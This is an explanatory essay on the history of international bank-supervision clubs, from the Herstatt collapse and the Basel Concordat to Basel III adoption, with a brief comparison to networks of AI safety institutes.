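# How Informal Clubs of Financial Regulators Became Standard-Setting Bodies, and Whether AI Safety Institutes Could Do the Same

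## What a club of regulators is and how the main ones fit together

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions (countries, plus territories such as Hong Kong that make their own financial rules). Its members write minimum standards for banks, above all for how much of their own money banks must have to absorb losses. The Committee is not based on a treaty. Under its *Charter*, it has no supranational authority, its decisions have no legal force, and its members decide by consensus.

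Most countries with international banks follow the Basel Committee's rules, including countries with no seat on the Committee. According to the Committee's own history, its first capital standard, of 1988, spread from the member countries to virtually every country with active international banks. Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, asked 100 non-member jurisdictions what they had adopted. All 100 had some version of the capital rules. Sixty had the main elements of Basel III (the version that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis), ten had Basel II, and thirty still used the 1988 standard.

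That result should be discounted somewhat, because the survey covers only the jurisdictions that answered and came from the Financial Stability Institute, which the Committee helped to found. Adoption was also loose. Of the 100, 97 had adjusted the rules for some or all of their banks, and only 16 had adopted the leverage ratio, a simpler limit on borrowing that ignores how risky each asset is. The Committee's own members had agreed to have the final parts of Basel III in effect from 1 January 2023, but by 30 September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of them had published the rules and 47% had put all of them into force. So countries follow the standards in outline, often with changes and delays, which is still a lot for rules that nobody has to adopt.

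### Clubs, soft law and standards

A *regulator club* is a standing group of national authorities that meets and agrees on common practices without a treaty. Examples are the Basel Committee and, outside finance, the International Competition Network, in which antitrust authorities compare their policies. Scholars call such groups transgovernmental or transnational regulatory networks. Their members are agencies, and those on the Basel Committee are typically represented by a head of banking supervision or a deputy central bank governor. The Committee's Charter asks members to send people senior enough to commit their institutions.

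Clubs of regulators agree on *soft law*, meaning rules that no court can enforce as international law. The 1988 capital standard is the usual example, since the central bank governors behind it made only an informal commitment to apply it at home. Canada would have broken no international law by never adopting the minimum, but once Canada writes it into its own rules, a Canadian bank that falls below it is in breach of those rules.

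A *standard-setting body* is an organisation whose published rules national authorities are expected to adopt. One example is the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which does for stock and bond markets roughly what the Basel Committee does for banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' bank in Basel, hosts several others, and BIS's *Committees* describes them as setting standards "in the expectation that individual national authorities will implement them". Many clubs never set standards. Central bankers have met at the BIS since 1964 to discuss currency markets, for instance, and a group can do that usefully for decades without writing rules.

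### Why supervising banks country by country falls short

A bank with offices abroad has a *home supervisor* in the country of its head office and a *host supervisor* in each other country where it has a branch or subsidiary. If a German bank has a branch in New York, the American host supervisor can inspect the branch but not the loans held in Germany that could make it fail. The German home supervisor is responsible for the whole bank but may struggle to get information from abroad. Unless the two agree on who supervises what, each can assume the other is watching.

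A bank's failure can also harm banks in countries whose supervisors had no power over it, as American banks found in 1974 when the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt. Alexander (2003), in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, compares this harm to pollution. A bank considers the risk of losing its own money but not the damage its collapse would do to others, so it takes more risk than society would choose. A regulator can correct for this by making the bank hold more capital, but national regulators have less reason to protect another country's depositors than their own.

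The usual tool is the *capital ratio*, a bank's own loss-absorbing funds as a share of its assets. Regulators normally weight the assets by risk, so a risky loan needs more capital behind it than a safe one. The 1988 standard set the minimum at 8%, so a bank with $1 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least $80 million of capital.

A lower minimum capital ratio lets a bank lend more and earn its owners a higher return. Suppose two banks each have $80 million of capital, and all their loans carry a risk weight of 100%. The first must keep a ratio of 8%, so it can lend 80 / 0.08 = $1,000 million. The second, in a laxer country, must keep only 4%, so it can lend 80 / 0.04 = $2,000 million. If both earn a profit of 1% on their loans, the first makes $10 million, a 12.5% return on its capital, and the second makes $20 million, a 25% return. The second can therefore charge borrowers less than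 the first and still give its owners a higher return. But if 5% of all loans go bad, the first bank loses $50 million and has $30 million of capital left. The second loses $100 million, and its lenders, perhaps including the first bank, bear the $20 million that its capital can't cover.

*Regulatory arbitrage* is the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are laxest, as when a bank books its loans through a subsidiary in the 4% country. A country that raises its minimum alone makes its own banks safer, but it also sends business to foreign rivals and remains exposed if those rivals fail. Every regulator may therefore prefer that all countries be strict, yet hesitate to go first. The two stated reasons for the 1988 standard were to remove this source of unequal competition and to make the banking system more stable.

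Countries can still set requirements above the Basel III minimums, and *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) reports that the resulting differences have fed perceptions of an uneven playing field and are now central to debates about banks' competitiveness.

Deciding who supervises which part of a bank is mostly a matter of coordination, because once officials have agreed on a sensible split, few of them gain by departing from it. Keeping to a common minimum standard is harder, because each country gains a little by quietly going easier on its own banks, so somebody has to check.

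### The main bodies

Several overlapping groups share this work. The membership figures below are the groups' own, from the BIS's *Timeline*, IOSCO and the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

| Body | Founded | Members | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 1930 | 63 central banks | Bank for central banks; host to most of the clubs |
| Group of Ten (G10) | Early 1960s | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the UK and the US, with Switzerland as an associate | Its central bank governors created the Basel Committee and approved its early work |
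| Basel Committee | 1974 | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Standards for banks |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Mid-1970s | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US | Political direction; its finance ministers and governors founded the Financial Stability Forum |
| IOSCO | 1983 | Over 200, from 130 jurisdictions, with securities regulators at the core | Standards for securities markets |
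| Financial Stability Forum | 1999 | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, mainly from the G7, with international bodies | Spotting weaknesses in the financial system; replaced in 2009 |
| Group of 20 (G20) | 1999 | Large advanced and emerging economies and the European Union | Political direction, at leaders' level since 2008 |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | 2009 | 70 institutions, drawn from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies (year to March 2024) | Coordinating the standard setters and following up on what countries adopt |

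The G7 and G20 are groups of governments with political weight but little technical staff. The Basel Committee and IOSCO have the technical staff. The FSB sits between them, and its members include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, as well as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Basel Committee and IOSCO themselves (Bourgey, Riesi and Rispal, 2024, *In 15 years, the Financial Stability Board has become the "guardian" of global financial stability*). Its secretariat has 38 people, which is small for a body in that position.

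Basel III shows how the parts work together. Negotiators agreed the overall design in July 2010. In September the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the Basel Committee, announced the new minimum ratios. The G20 leaders endorsed the package in Seoul in November, and the Committee agreed it and published the text in December. A bank had no new legal duty until its jurisdiction wrote the standards into its own rules, and most of the delay since then has come from that stage.

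The BIS is older than all of these groups. Governments created it by treaty in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War and to help central banks cooperate. The reparations work ended within about two years. In 1944 the Bretton Woods Conference, which set up the IMF, voted to dissolve the BIS, and the United States did not agree to set that vote aside until 1948. The BIS survived as a bank and a meeting place for central banks. It manages their reserves and gold, has at times arranged emergency credit for them, and publishes research and banking statistics. Its 63 members come from countries that produce about 95% of world output.

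The BIS supports rule-making by hosting six committees, including the Basel Committee, and providing their secretariats, which prepare meetings and draft papers. The Basel Committee's staff are mostly officials on loan from its members. BIS's *Overview* also lists three hosted associations with separate legal identities, one of which is the FSB. IOSCO has its own offices in Madrid. The BIS says that political responsibility for financial rules stays with domestic policymakers, which is legally accurate. But a host also provides continuity, and a club in a field without one has to find or build one. When the G10 governors wanted a committee of supervisors in 1974, they already met regularly in Basel, where the BIS had a building, a staff and a habit of discretion.

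### Two explanations of their influence

Shared expertise and trust are one explanation for why officials from dozens of countries apply rules that nobody can make them apply. Supervisors have similar training and face similar problems, so they understand each other better than diplomats would. People who meet several times a year learn whom they can trust, share information they would not put in a letter, and go home prepared to argue for what they agreed. Alexander notes that the Committee credits close personal contacts between supervisors with helping to solve problems. Expertise can also lead countries outside the club to adopt its rules. A small country may lack the staff to design a capital regime, and Hohl and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of the first Basel rules made them easy to adopt.

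The other answer is the market power of a few states. If the countries with the largest financial centres agree on a rule, anyone who wants to do business there has a reason to follow it, whatever they think of its merits. The Committee's members account for 90% of the world's banking assets. A host supervisor can refuse a licence to a bank whose home rules look weak, and Hohl and colleagues find that authorities outside the Committee want other countries to see their rules as rigorous. On this view, strong states use the friendly meetings to work out terms. Turk (2014) states this thesis in the subtitle of *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis*: "Rational States and Interdependence, not Regulatory Networks and Soft Law".

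Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, wrote about the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the antitrust network in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. In a 2009 summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, he argued that the informality, decentralisation and specialisation that admirers like in these clubs are what limit them. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, published on the same blog that year, defended the clubs with a list of achievements that starts with bank capital. It took Verdier's point to be that members can ignore a club whenever they dislike its rules.

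Trust and market power predict different behavior when a rule becomes expensive for a powerful member. If trust matters more, the others should carry on and the reluctant member should feel some pressure to join them. If market power matters more, the others should wait to see what the large market decides. Recent evidence is mixed. *Splintering of the international capital framework*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, reports that the EU and the UK have put off parts of the final Basel III package to see how the American approach settles. That looks like market power. Australia, Canada, China and Japan went ahead while the American timetable was still uncertain (some with transitional arrangements), which is harder to explain that way.

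Trust alone also doesn't explain why progress has been so uneven. Verdier (2013) points out that regulators long had detailed rules on bank capital but made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. Insurance supervisors had a club of their own, so regular meetings cannot have been enough. I think trust explains how officials reach an agreement and market power explains much of how widely it is adopted, though the 100-jurisdiction survey is consistent with either explanation.

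### The order of the work

Anyone building such a body in another field faces much the same tasks. That includes the national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, which have had a network of their own since November 2024. In finance the tasks came in roughly this order:

1. Convene the right officials. The G10 governors did this in December 1974.
2. Take a modest first task. The Basel Committee began in 1975 with a paper on how home and host supervisors should divide their duties.
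3. Agree a first common rule, which for banks was the 8% minimum of 1988.
4. Widen the circle. Supervisors from outside the G10 helped to write the Committee's core principles of 1997, years before the Committee took in many more members after the 2007–09 crisis.
5. Win a political mandate, as the FSB did from the G20 in 2009.
6. Choose a legal form. The FSB became an association under Swiss law in 2013, while the Basel Committee still has no legal personality.
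7. Get the rules applied. The Committee has run peer reviews, in which officials from some members assess the rules of another, since 2012.
8. Settle who has a seat, and who only gets consulted.

The order of these steps varies. The Financial Stability Forum had the G7's backing two months before it first met, whereas the Basel Committee worked for more than a decade before it had a common capital rule to offer. Membership is an issue at every stage, because the members at the third step write the rule that everyone else is later asked to adopt.

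## The Herstatt failure and the founding of the Basel Committee, 1974–75

Bankhaus Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne, the 35th largest in West Germany, that failed because it bet on exchange rates. Until the early 1970s governments held the main currencies at fixed rates against the dollar, so a bank gained or lost little by holding one rather than another. By the spring of 1973 they had let the rates float, and banks could make or lose money quickly by trading currencies. Currency trading brought in 4% of Herstatt's ordinary income in 1970, 15% in 1971, 9% in 1972 and 57% in 1973. The German government gave these figures to members of parliament two months after the collapse, in the Bundestag's *Zusammenbruch des Bankhauses I. D. Herstatt* (1974).

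A bank has an open position in a currency when it has agreed to buy more of it than it has agreed to sell, or the reverse, so it gains or loses money whenever the exchange rate moves. Iwan Herstatt, who ran the bank, assured supervisors that it kept its open positions within DM 25 million. When the bank closed, its known losses stood at DM 470 million, more than ten times its capital, which is usually put at about DM 44 million. Positions of DM 25 million can't plausibly lose that much. A single position that fell 20% would have had to be worth about DM 2.35 billion to lose DM 470 million, and that was roughly the bank's total assets. The bank probably lost the money over many trades, but its true positions must have been far above the limit it quoted.

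The authorities had more than two years of warnings. In March 1972 the Bundesbank, the West German central bank, recorded a report from Switzerland that Herstatt had taken on large currency commitments. It contacted Herstatt but learned nothing definite. The country's separate bank supervisor, the Bundesaufsichtsamt für das Kreditwesen (BAKred), heard rumours from the summer of 1973 and raised them several times with Herstatt's management, which always denied taking risks. When the central bank governors met in Basel on 11 and 12 February 1974, foreign central bankers told the Bundesbank's president, Karl Klasen, that Herstatt was operating on a very large scale in the forward market, where banks fix a price today for currency they will deliver later. Partly because of that conversation, BAKred wrote to Herstatt's auditors on 25 February and told them to concentrate on the currency business.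 The auditors got most of their information from the bank's management, found no losses and signed the accounts without reservation.

An informal warning about Herstatt had reached the right person four months before the bank failed and ten months before the governors asked a new committee to look into early warning. The weak point was the follow-up in Germany, where the supervisors asked the auditors, who asked the bank's management.

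The Bundesbank learned of the losses on the evening of Saturday 22 June 1974, and BAKred a day later. Hans Gerling, the insurance magnate who owned most of the bank, offered to sign for a debt of DM 470 million but put up no collateral. Three large German banks refused to give a guarantee because nobody could tell how big the loss would be, and Gerling withdrew his offer. The talks broke down on the afternoon of Wednesday 26 June, and BAKred withdrew Herstatt's licence the same day. Members of parliament later asked why it had not closed the bank on a Sunday, which would have avoided the trouble in New York. The government replied that BAKred had to act at once, before anyone entrusted more money to the bank or some creditors got their money out ahead of others. That is a reasonable answer for a supervisor responsible for German creditors, but nobody was responsible for protecting the banks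 in New York.

### Settlement risk

BAKred is usually said to have acted at 10:30 in the morning in New York, which was 3:30 in the afternoon in Germany. (Many accounts give the German time as 4:30, but Germany had no summer time in 1974 and New York was only five hours behind.) The time matters because a currency deal consists of two payments, and each currency moved through its own country's banks during that country's working day.

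Take a London bank that agreed on Monday 24 June to sell Herstatt DM 25 million for $10 million, with both sides to pay on the Wednesday:

1. On Wednesday morning the London bank's agent in Germany pays DM 25 million into Herstatt's account. It can't take the payment back.
2. Herstatt's agent in New York, Chase Manhattan Bank, is due to pay $10 million to the London bank later that day, once New York has opened.
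3. News arrives that Herstatt has lost its licence, and Chase doesn't pay.
4. The London bank has parted with DM 25 million and holds a claim for $10 million on a failed bank.

Herstatt closed after the London bank had paid its Deutsche Marks but before it received its dollars, so the bank stood to lose the full DM 25 million. Bankers call this danger *settlement risk*, or Herstatt risk. If Herstatt had closed on the Tuesday evening, before either payment, the London bank would have kept its marks and bought its dollars from somebody else. Even if the dollar had risen by 2%, that would have cost it only an extra DM 500,000.

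Norman, a Bank of England official, describes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (2015) how even banks that had never dealt with Herstatt got into difficulty, because other banks stopped paying each other on time. New York banks normally let foreign customers overdraw their accounts up to a credit line, so payments could go out before the covering money came in (*Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*). After 26 June they held payments back until the accounts were in credit. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told fellow central bankers at the BIS in early July that this had almost frozen the clearing, which had run until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days.

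On 1 July the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's big banks, began letting its members recall payments the morning after making them. The banks used the right only two or three times a day, by Coombs's account. But a bank in London or Amsterdam could no longer treat a dollar as received until a day later, and some continental banks began sending sterling payments that they could recall if the matching dollars did not arrive. London's clearing banks refused those orders, and on 16 July their chairman telexed New York to ask for the old rules back. The Dutch bankers' association sent a similar message a week later. Schroders, a London merchant bank, found that raising six-month deposits took half a day instead of five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, another merchant bank, could get no quotations in Switzerland, and in Germany it could deal normally in Hamburg but not in Frankfurt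 or Düsseldorf.

On 18 July the Governor of the Bank of England agreed that the Bank should let it be known, "delicately", that it would consider helping any British bank in trouble in the currency market. A private association in New York had changed a rule to protect its own members, leaving each country's authorities to deal with the effects on their own banks.

Time magazine called Herstatt the worst German banking collapse since the 1930s, though it was a small bank. The trade paper American Banker, in *'Icon of Systemic Risk' Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011), put the cost to other banks at about $620 million, which is best treated as a rough estimate. Central bankers were more alarmed by the trouble at other banks that year. Franklin National Bank in New York collapsed in October, also after currency fraud. According to the Oxford historian Catherine Schenk's *Moving Money*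 (2024), Lloyds, NatWest, Westdeutsche Landesbank, Banque de Bruxelles, Hambros and Union Bank of Switzerland all had scandals or large losses. Several of these were big, respectable banks that had expanded abroad faster than they could supervise their own traders.

### From emergency to committee

The first remedies were national. In early July fifteen German banks formed a pool to lend to sound banks that ran short of cash, and the German authorities drew up a rule that a bank's open currency positions should not exceed 30% of its capital. Herstatt had capital of DM 44 million, so the rule would have limited its open positions to about DM 13 million, roughly half the limit its management had claimed to be observing.

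The G10 Governors took up the matter at their regular meetings in Basel. The BIS summarized each country's existing rules and supervisory practices, and the Governors discussed the summary at their December 1974 meeting and decided to create a committee. *External and foreign exchange issues*, a chapter of Charles Goodhart's (2011) history of the Committee, reproduces its short mandate. Each country was to send two experts, one in supervision and one in foreign exchange. They were to start from the BIS summary and "give particular attention to the need for an early warning system". The Governors added that "the quality of supervision is at least as important as the regulations themselves", which fit what had gone wrong in Cologne.

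The mandate doesn't mention writing rules or dividing responsibility between home and host supervisors. The Basel Committee's own history gives a slightly different impression, since it says that closing the gaps in international supervision was an important aim "at the outset". Closing those gaps became the Committee's main work within months. But Goodhart reads the mandate as showing that, when the Governors set up the Committee, they were instead concerned about Herstatt, the turmoil in the currency markets and whether international capital flows could continue.

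The new body, first called the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, met on 6 and 7 February 1975. The BIS announced the committee five days later in a two-paragraph press release, which described a committee of experts that would assist the Governors in their "surveillance and exchange of information". It named only the chairman, George Blunden, head of banking supervision at the Bank of England.

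The historian Alexis Drach (2018) traced the careers of 50 of the 127 people who attended the Basel Committee up to the end of 1987, in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*. The delegates were senior officials, below the rank of central bank governor, from the G10 countries plus Switzerland and Luxembourg, twelve countries in all. David Willey, who sat on the Committee from its first year, was a vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York with a doctorate in economics. Gérard Aubanel, one of the first French delegates, had worked at the IMF and the European Commission. Most of the others had spent nearly all their working lives at home. No training in bank supervision existed at the time, so they had learned on the job, in countries that supervised banks very differently. The United States sent only central bankers until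 1978, when John Heimann, head of the national bank regulator (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), took a seat.

### The European supervisors who were there first

Some of the European delegates already knew each other from the Groupe de Contact, an informal club of bank supervisors from European Economic Community (EEC) countries that had met since the early 1970s. The Nordic supervisors also had a group. Drach finds that at least seven European members of the Basel Committee in its first thirteen years also sat on the Groupe de Contact at some point. One was Albert Dondelinger of Luxembourg, after whom the Groupe was sometimes named. The Groupe had worked on which supervisor is responsible for which part of an international bank, and the Basel Committee soon took up the same question.

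Official talks in Europe about bank regulation began even earlier. *Banking Union in Historical Perspective* (Mourlon-Druol, 2016) describes how the European Commission began in 1965 to look for ways to align the banking laws of the EEC's member states. The Commission wanted a common market in banking and saw a link with plans for monetary union; it was not responding to a crisis. In 1972 it produced a draft law covering nearly everything from licences and capital ratios to deposit insurance and the closing of failed banks. Government experts met 21 times between 1969 and late 1973 without agreeing on it, and the Commission then fell back on smaller, separate laws.

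Britain, which took part as an applicant from October 1972, was the main obstacle in the later meetings. It had no developed written banking law, and the Bank of England supervised banks through conversation and custom. A Bank official called the draft's philosophy "diametrically opposed to our system of informal supervision". The Treasury feared for London's position as a banking centre.

International cooperation among bank supervisors was already on the agenda before Herstatt collapsed, in a European forum that had just failed to agree on written rules and had no American, Japanese, Canadian or Swiss members. The events of 1974 showed that the problem involved New York and Zurich as much as Brussels, and gave the central bank governors, who could act without legislation, a reason to take up the subject. A failure in another country would perhaps have had the same effect, and there had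 been several by the end of 1974.

### Choices in the mandate

The Governors had the authority to handle supervision themselves, but it was a technical field that few of them followed closely, and they could not have written the reports. They handed the work to officials and kept the final say, which gave them expertise without giving up control. Some of the delegates came from agencies separate from the central banks, such as BAKred in Germany and the Federal Banking Commission in Switzerland, and relations between such agencies and the central banks could be tense. Drach thinks that their presence, together with the members' technical knowledge, gave the Committee a fair amount of independence from the Governors it advised.

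The minutes of the first meeting, as Drach reports them, show that members wanted to learn from each other and exchange information, and did not intend to harmonise their regulations. It is hard to imagine the Bank of England agreeing to anything stronger after Britain's recent quarrel with the Commission, and the central bank of the world's largest currency market would have been hard to do without. Blunden still held the same view after two years as chair. In a 1977 speech that Schenk quotes, he called supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and saw no prospect of any country placing it under an international authority.

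But in December 1975 Blunden told the members that anyone who used the Committee's conclusions to strengthen his position with his own country's banks was acting quite legitimately. Once supervisors do that, an opinion they agreed on with foreign colleagues starts to work like a standard at home, even if nobody calls it one.

The Committee put an early warning system on the agenda of all five of its meetings in 1975. According to Goodhart, the members soon found they were unwilling to build one. Schenk argues that this was because central banks did not want to dilute their sovereignty over their own banking systems, and none wanted to become the lender of last resort for international payments.

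The German episode also suggests a practical difficulty with a warning system, which works only if supervisors tell foreign colleagues about a bank that may be failing. Those colleagues supervise banks that would gain from withdrawing their money first. The German authorities had excluded even the city of Cologne, a large creditor, from the rescue talks because they feared that insiders would use what they learned at the expense of everyone else. In August the government cited banking secrecy when it declined to tell parliament the size of the city's deposits. Officials working under rules like these would have found it hard to circulate lists of weak banks to eleven other countries.

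The Committee turned to the question the Groupe de Contact had been working on, and before the end of 1975 it had produced its paper on home and host supervisors. It survived dropping the only specific task it was given, which may be the most useful detail in the founding for anyone designing such a body. The mandate also named a general field and a group of people, so the members still had a reason to meet when the task turned out to require more than they were willing to give.

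### Twenty-eight years to deal with settlement risk

Neither the Committee's mandate nor its early work dealt with the gap between the two payments. Another group could have taken up the problem. In February 1974, four months before Herstatt closed, the G10 Governors had approved a working party on electronic systems for international payments, mainly to monitor SWIFT, a network that commercial banks were building to send payment instructions to each other. The working party reported in 1977 that SWIFT posed no major problem for central banks over the next three years. SWIFT carried only the instructions, and the money still moved through accounts at correspondent banks (banks that hold accounts for foreign banks and pay on their behalf).

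Schenk argues that the central banks left settlement to the banks because they believed the banks' own interest in avoiding losses would produce a solution. The banks developed only partial solutions. In 1984 Chemical Bank, an American bank, began organising a scheme in London for *netting*, in which two banks that owe each other $10 million and $9 million settle with a single payment of $1 million. The scheme started in 1987 and had ten participants by the end of that year. An earlier study had estimated that netting would cut the amount each bank had at risk by about $350 million a day. Netting did not change the order in which banks made the remaining payments.

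In 1990 the G10 central banks published minimum standards for netting schemes and set up a permanent Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, separate from the Basel Committee. Its surveys showed how little the banks had done on their own. At the end of 1993 only 11% of the large international banks it asked were measuring their settlement risk properly, and four years later still only 39% were. In a 1997 survey, 81% of the banks were exposed for one to two days on dollar-yen trades, counted from when they could no longer cancel their own payment to when they knew the other had arrived. The London bank in the case above would have been exposed for some hours.

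Two private schemes, one European and one American, competed for years to solve the problem but ran into legal and technical obstacles. According to Schenk, the payments committee spurred them on by signalling that it might pass the subject to the Basel Committee, whose members could make banks hold extra capital against currency settlement risk. The two schemes merged, and in 1997 the banks founded CLS (Continuous Linked Settlement) Bank, which opened in 2002 with 39 banks and seven currencies. Each side of a trade pays its currency to CLS, which pays out both sides or neither. Under this system, the London bank in the example would have got its DM 25 million back.

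*Forgotten and remembered nightmares* (2026), a chapter on how bankers and officials remembered Herstatt, attributes the delay to technical and legal obstacles that the banks could not overcome alone and to poor coordination among the central banks. It rules out forgetfulness because the memory stayed strong throughout. Schenk also gives evidence that many banks did not regard the risk as urgent. Every bank that traded currencies had faced this exposure since 1974, and appeals from central banks had not persuaded them to pay for removing it. The prospect of a capital charge persuaded them, and by 1997 the Basel Committee had been setting capital standards for nearly a decade. By 2013 CLS was settling about half of the world's daily currency trading.

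## Dividing supervision between countries, 1975–1992

American banks had 131 branches abroad in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980, according to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. Most supervisors paid little attention to this growth until the end of 1973. The Bank of England's *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977) said they had seen no immediate cause for concern. When the Basel Committee started work, countries disagreed about whose job it was to supervise a bank's foreign offices. The Committee answered this question in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, dated 28 September 1975. The G10 Governors endorsed the report that December, and it soon became known as the Concordat.

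The Concordat divided the work by the legal form of the office and by what the supervisor was checking. A *branch* is legally part of the bank that opened it. A *subsidiary* is a separate company abroad that the bank wholly or mostly owns, and a *joint venture* is a separate company that two or more parents control together. *Solvency* means having enough capital to absorb losses. *Liquidity* means having the cash to pay what falls due now, which a solvent bank can lack if its money is tied up in long-term loans.

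The table gives the supervisor with primary responsibility in each case, under the 1975 text and the 1983 revision.

| Foreign office | Solvency, 1975 | Solvency, 1983 | Liquidity, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home | Home | Host |
| Subsidiary | Host | Home and host jointly | Host |
| Joint venture | Host | Normally host; joint in some cases, such as when one bank dominates | Host |

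A branch's losses are its parent's losses, so only the home supervisor can judge whether the bank can bear them. The Concordat made host supervisors responsible for liquidity because a foreign office raises cash in the local market under local rules. Host supervisors were also mainly responsible for subsidiaries, which are companies under the host country's law. But a parent may feel obliged to rescue its subsidiary, so the Concordat asked home supervisors to take account of that "moral commitment".

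### Why the split was easier to agree than a common rule

Once officials have agreed on a split of duties, it mostly needs no enforcement, and this one also required few of them to change how they worked. Peter Cooke, who succeeded Blunden as chairman in 1977, described the members' differences in the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* (1981). Some countries had detailed banking statutes and others informal arrangements, and only some sent examiners into banks. A common rule would have made at least one country give up its own method. By contrast, when GAO reported in 1986, the Committee had been working for more than two years to bring capital standards closer together, and its members still differed on what counted as capital, how to measure it and how much was enough.

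The Concordat also did not commit countries to rescuing banks. Cooke stressed that a country could agree to supervise a bank without promising to lend to it in a crisis. Accepting responsibility took only some staff time and perhaps risked some embarrassment later. The wording was also loose, because the members believed that no clear-cut rule could settle every case. The agreement was an achievement for people who had hardly been in contact a few years before, but it was easy to reach partly because it settled so little.

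The text was not published until 1981. Supervisors outside the Committee knew of it earlier, because officials from about eighty countries discussed its terms at a conference in London in July 1979. But before 1981, a bank considering a loan to another bank's foreign subsidiary had no published text showing who was supposed to supervise that subsidiary.

### Banco Ambrosiano and the 1983 revision

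In his 1981 paper Cooke said that the Committee had recently reviewed the Concordat and found it "still soundly based". The following year Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank, failed together with its Luxembourg subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. The subsidiary was technically a holding company, which exists mainly to own shares in other companies. Neither Italy nor Luxembourg treated it as a bank, so neither supervised it, and neither took responsibility for it when it failed. The 1975 Concordat had recognised that countries might define a bank differently, but it gave no examples and no remedy.

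The Governors asked the Committee to look again, and in May 1983 they approved the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983). If a bank owned a holding company, the bank's home supervisor now had to make sure that someone adequately supervised the holding company and everything beneath it, or else not allow the bank to operate it. Host supervisors were also to judge the home country's supervision, and to discourage or forbid entry if they found it inadequate. The revision addressed who should have supervised Ambrosiano's Luxembourg company, but it again did not cover who should lend to a failing bank, so it left open who should pay the company's creditors.

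The larger change was *consolidated supervision*, in which the home supervisor assesses the capital and risks of a bank and its subsidiaries worldwide as if they were a single firm. The idea first arose in the Groupe de Contact, the European supervisors' club, and the Committee recommended it to the Governors in 1978. According to the Basel Committee's *Consolidated Supervision*, the aim is to stop banks from using subsidiaries in lax countries for regulatory arbitrage.

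### One bank in three countries

Suppose a bank in country A has $100 million of capital, and its home country requires a capital ratio of at least 8%. The Committee had no common minimum until 1988. The bank lends $960 million at home and $250 million through a branch in country C. It also pays $40 million for all the shares of a holding company in country B. The holding company borrows $960 million from foreign banks and lends $1,000 million.

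Under the 1975 text:

1. C's supervisor checks that the branch can pay its bills each day.
2. A's supervisor counts the branch's loans with the parent's. It sees assets of 960 + 250 + 40 = $1,250 million and a ratio of 100 / 1,250 = 8%, which is just enough.
3. The holding company's solvency is mainly B's responsibility, but B's law doesn't treat it as a bank. No supervisor looks at the $1,000 million of loans.

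Under the 1983 text:

1. C's supervisor still watches the branch's liquidity. It should also ask whether A supervises the whole group properly, and may restrict the branch if it doesn't.
2. B's supervisor should tell A that it isn't in a position to supervise the holding company.
3. A's supervisor consolidates. The $40 million of shares cancels out against the holding company's own capital, which leaves loans of 960 + 250 + 1,000 = $2,210 million and a ratio of 100 / 2,210 = 4.5%.

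To get back to 8% the bank needs about $177 million of capital, so A's supervisor can make it raise another $77 million or cut its lending. Without that step, a 5% loss on the holding company's loans, or $50 million, would wipe out the company's $40 million and leave its lenders $10 million short unless the parent chose to pay.

Some home supervisors would have caught this before 1983. By 1981, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had for several years required banks to consolidate their branches and significant wholly owned subsidiaries. Britain began to phase in consolidation during 1979, and Switzerland adopted the necessary provisions in December 1980, but West Germany was still preparing a law. Even after 1983, A's supervisor could do this calculation only if B's secrecy laws let it see the figures. The principles were also only guidelines, which members had agreed to work towards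 "according to the means available to them".

### The 1990 supplement on information

No single bank failure prompted the next revision. Supervisors from about seventy-five countries outside the G10 endorsed the 1983 principles at a conference in Rome in 1984, and the Committee then worked with a group of offshore financial centres on how to share information. They circulated recommendations in 1987, and the Committee reissued these in April 1990 as a supplement to the Concordat.

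The Basel Committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990) is frank about why so little information moved. Host supervisors were short of staff and often didn't know what a home supervisor would want to hear. Home supervisors saw little reason to ask about a small office that was giving no trouble, although a problem too small to show up in the group's accounts could grow into a large loss. Some countries' secrecy laws also stopped a subsidiary from passing customers' names to its own parent bank. (Securities regulators had their own difficulties with sharing information, and IOSCO later wrote a memorandum for its members to sign.)

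The new wording specified when supervisors should contact each other. Before granting a licence, a host supervisor should routinely check that the home supervisor has no objection. If it suspects a serious problem in a foreign office, it should tell the home supervisor without waiting to be asked, and where possible it should warn the home supervisor before withdrawing a licence. The Committee urged countries to relax their secrecy laws on four conditions: the recipient uses the information only for supervision, information can flow both ways, the law keeps it confidential, and the recipient tries to consult the sender before acting on it. These recommendations were also statements of best practice, with no penalty for a country that ignored them.

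### BCCI and the 1992 minimum standards

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No single authority supervised the whole group. The US authorities indicted BCCI for money laundering in 1988, and in July 1991 supervisors in several countries closed it because of large-scale fraud. Caesar, in *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform* (1992), cites BCCI as a "classic failure of international coordination of bank supervision".

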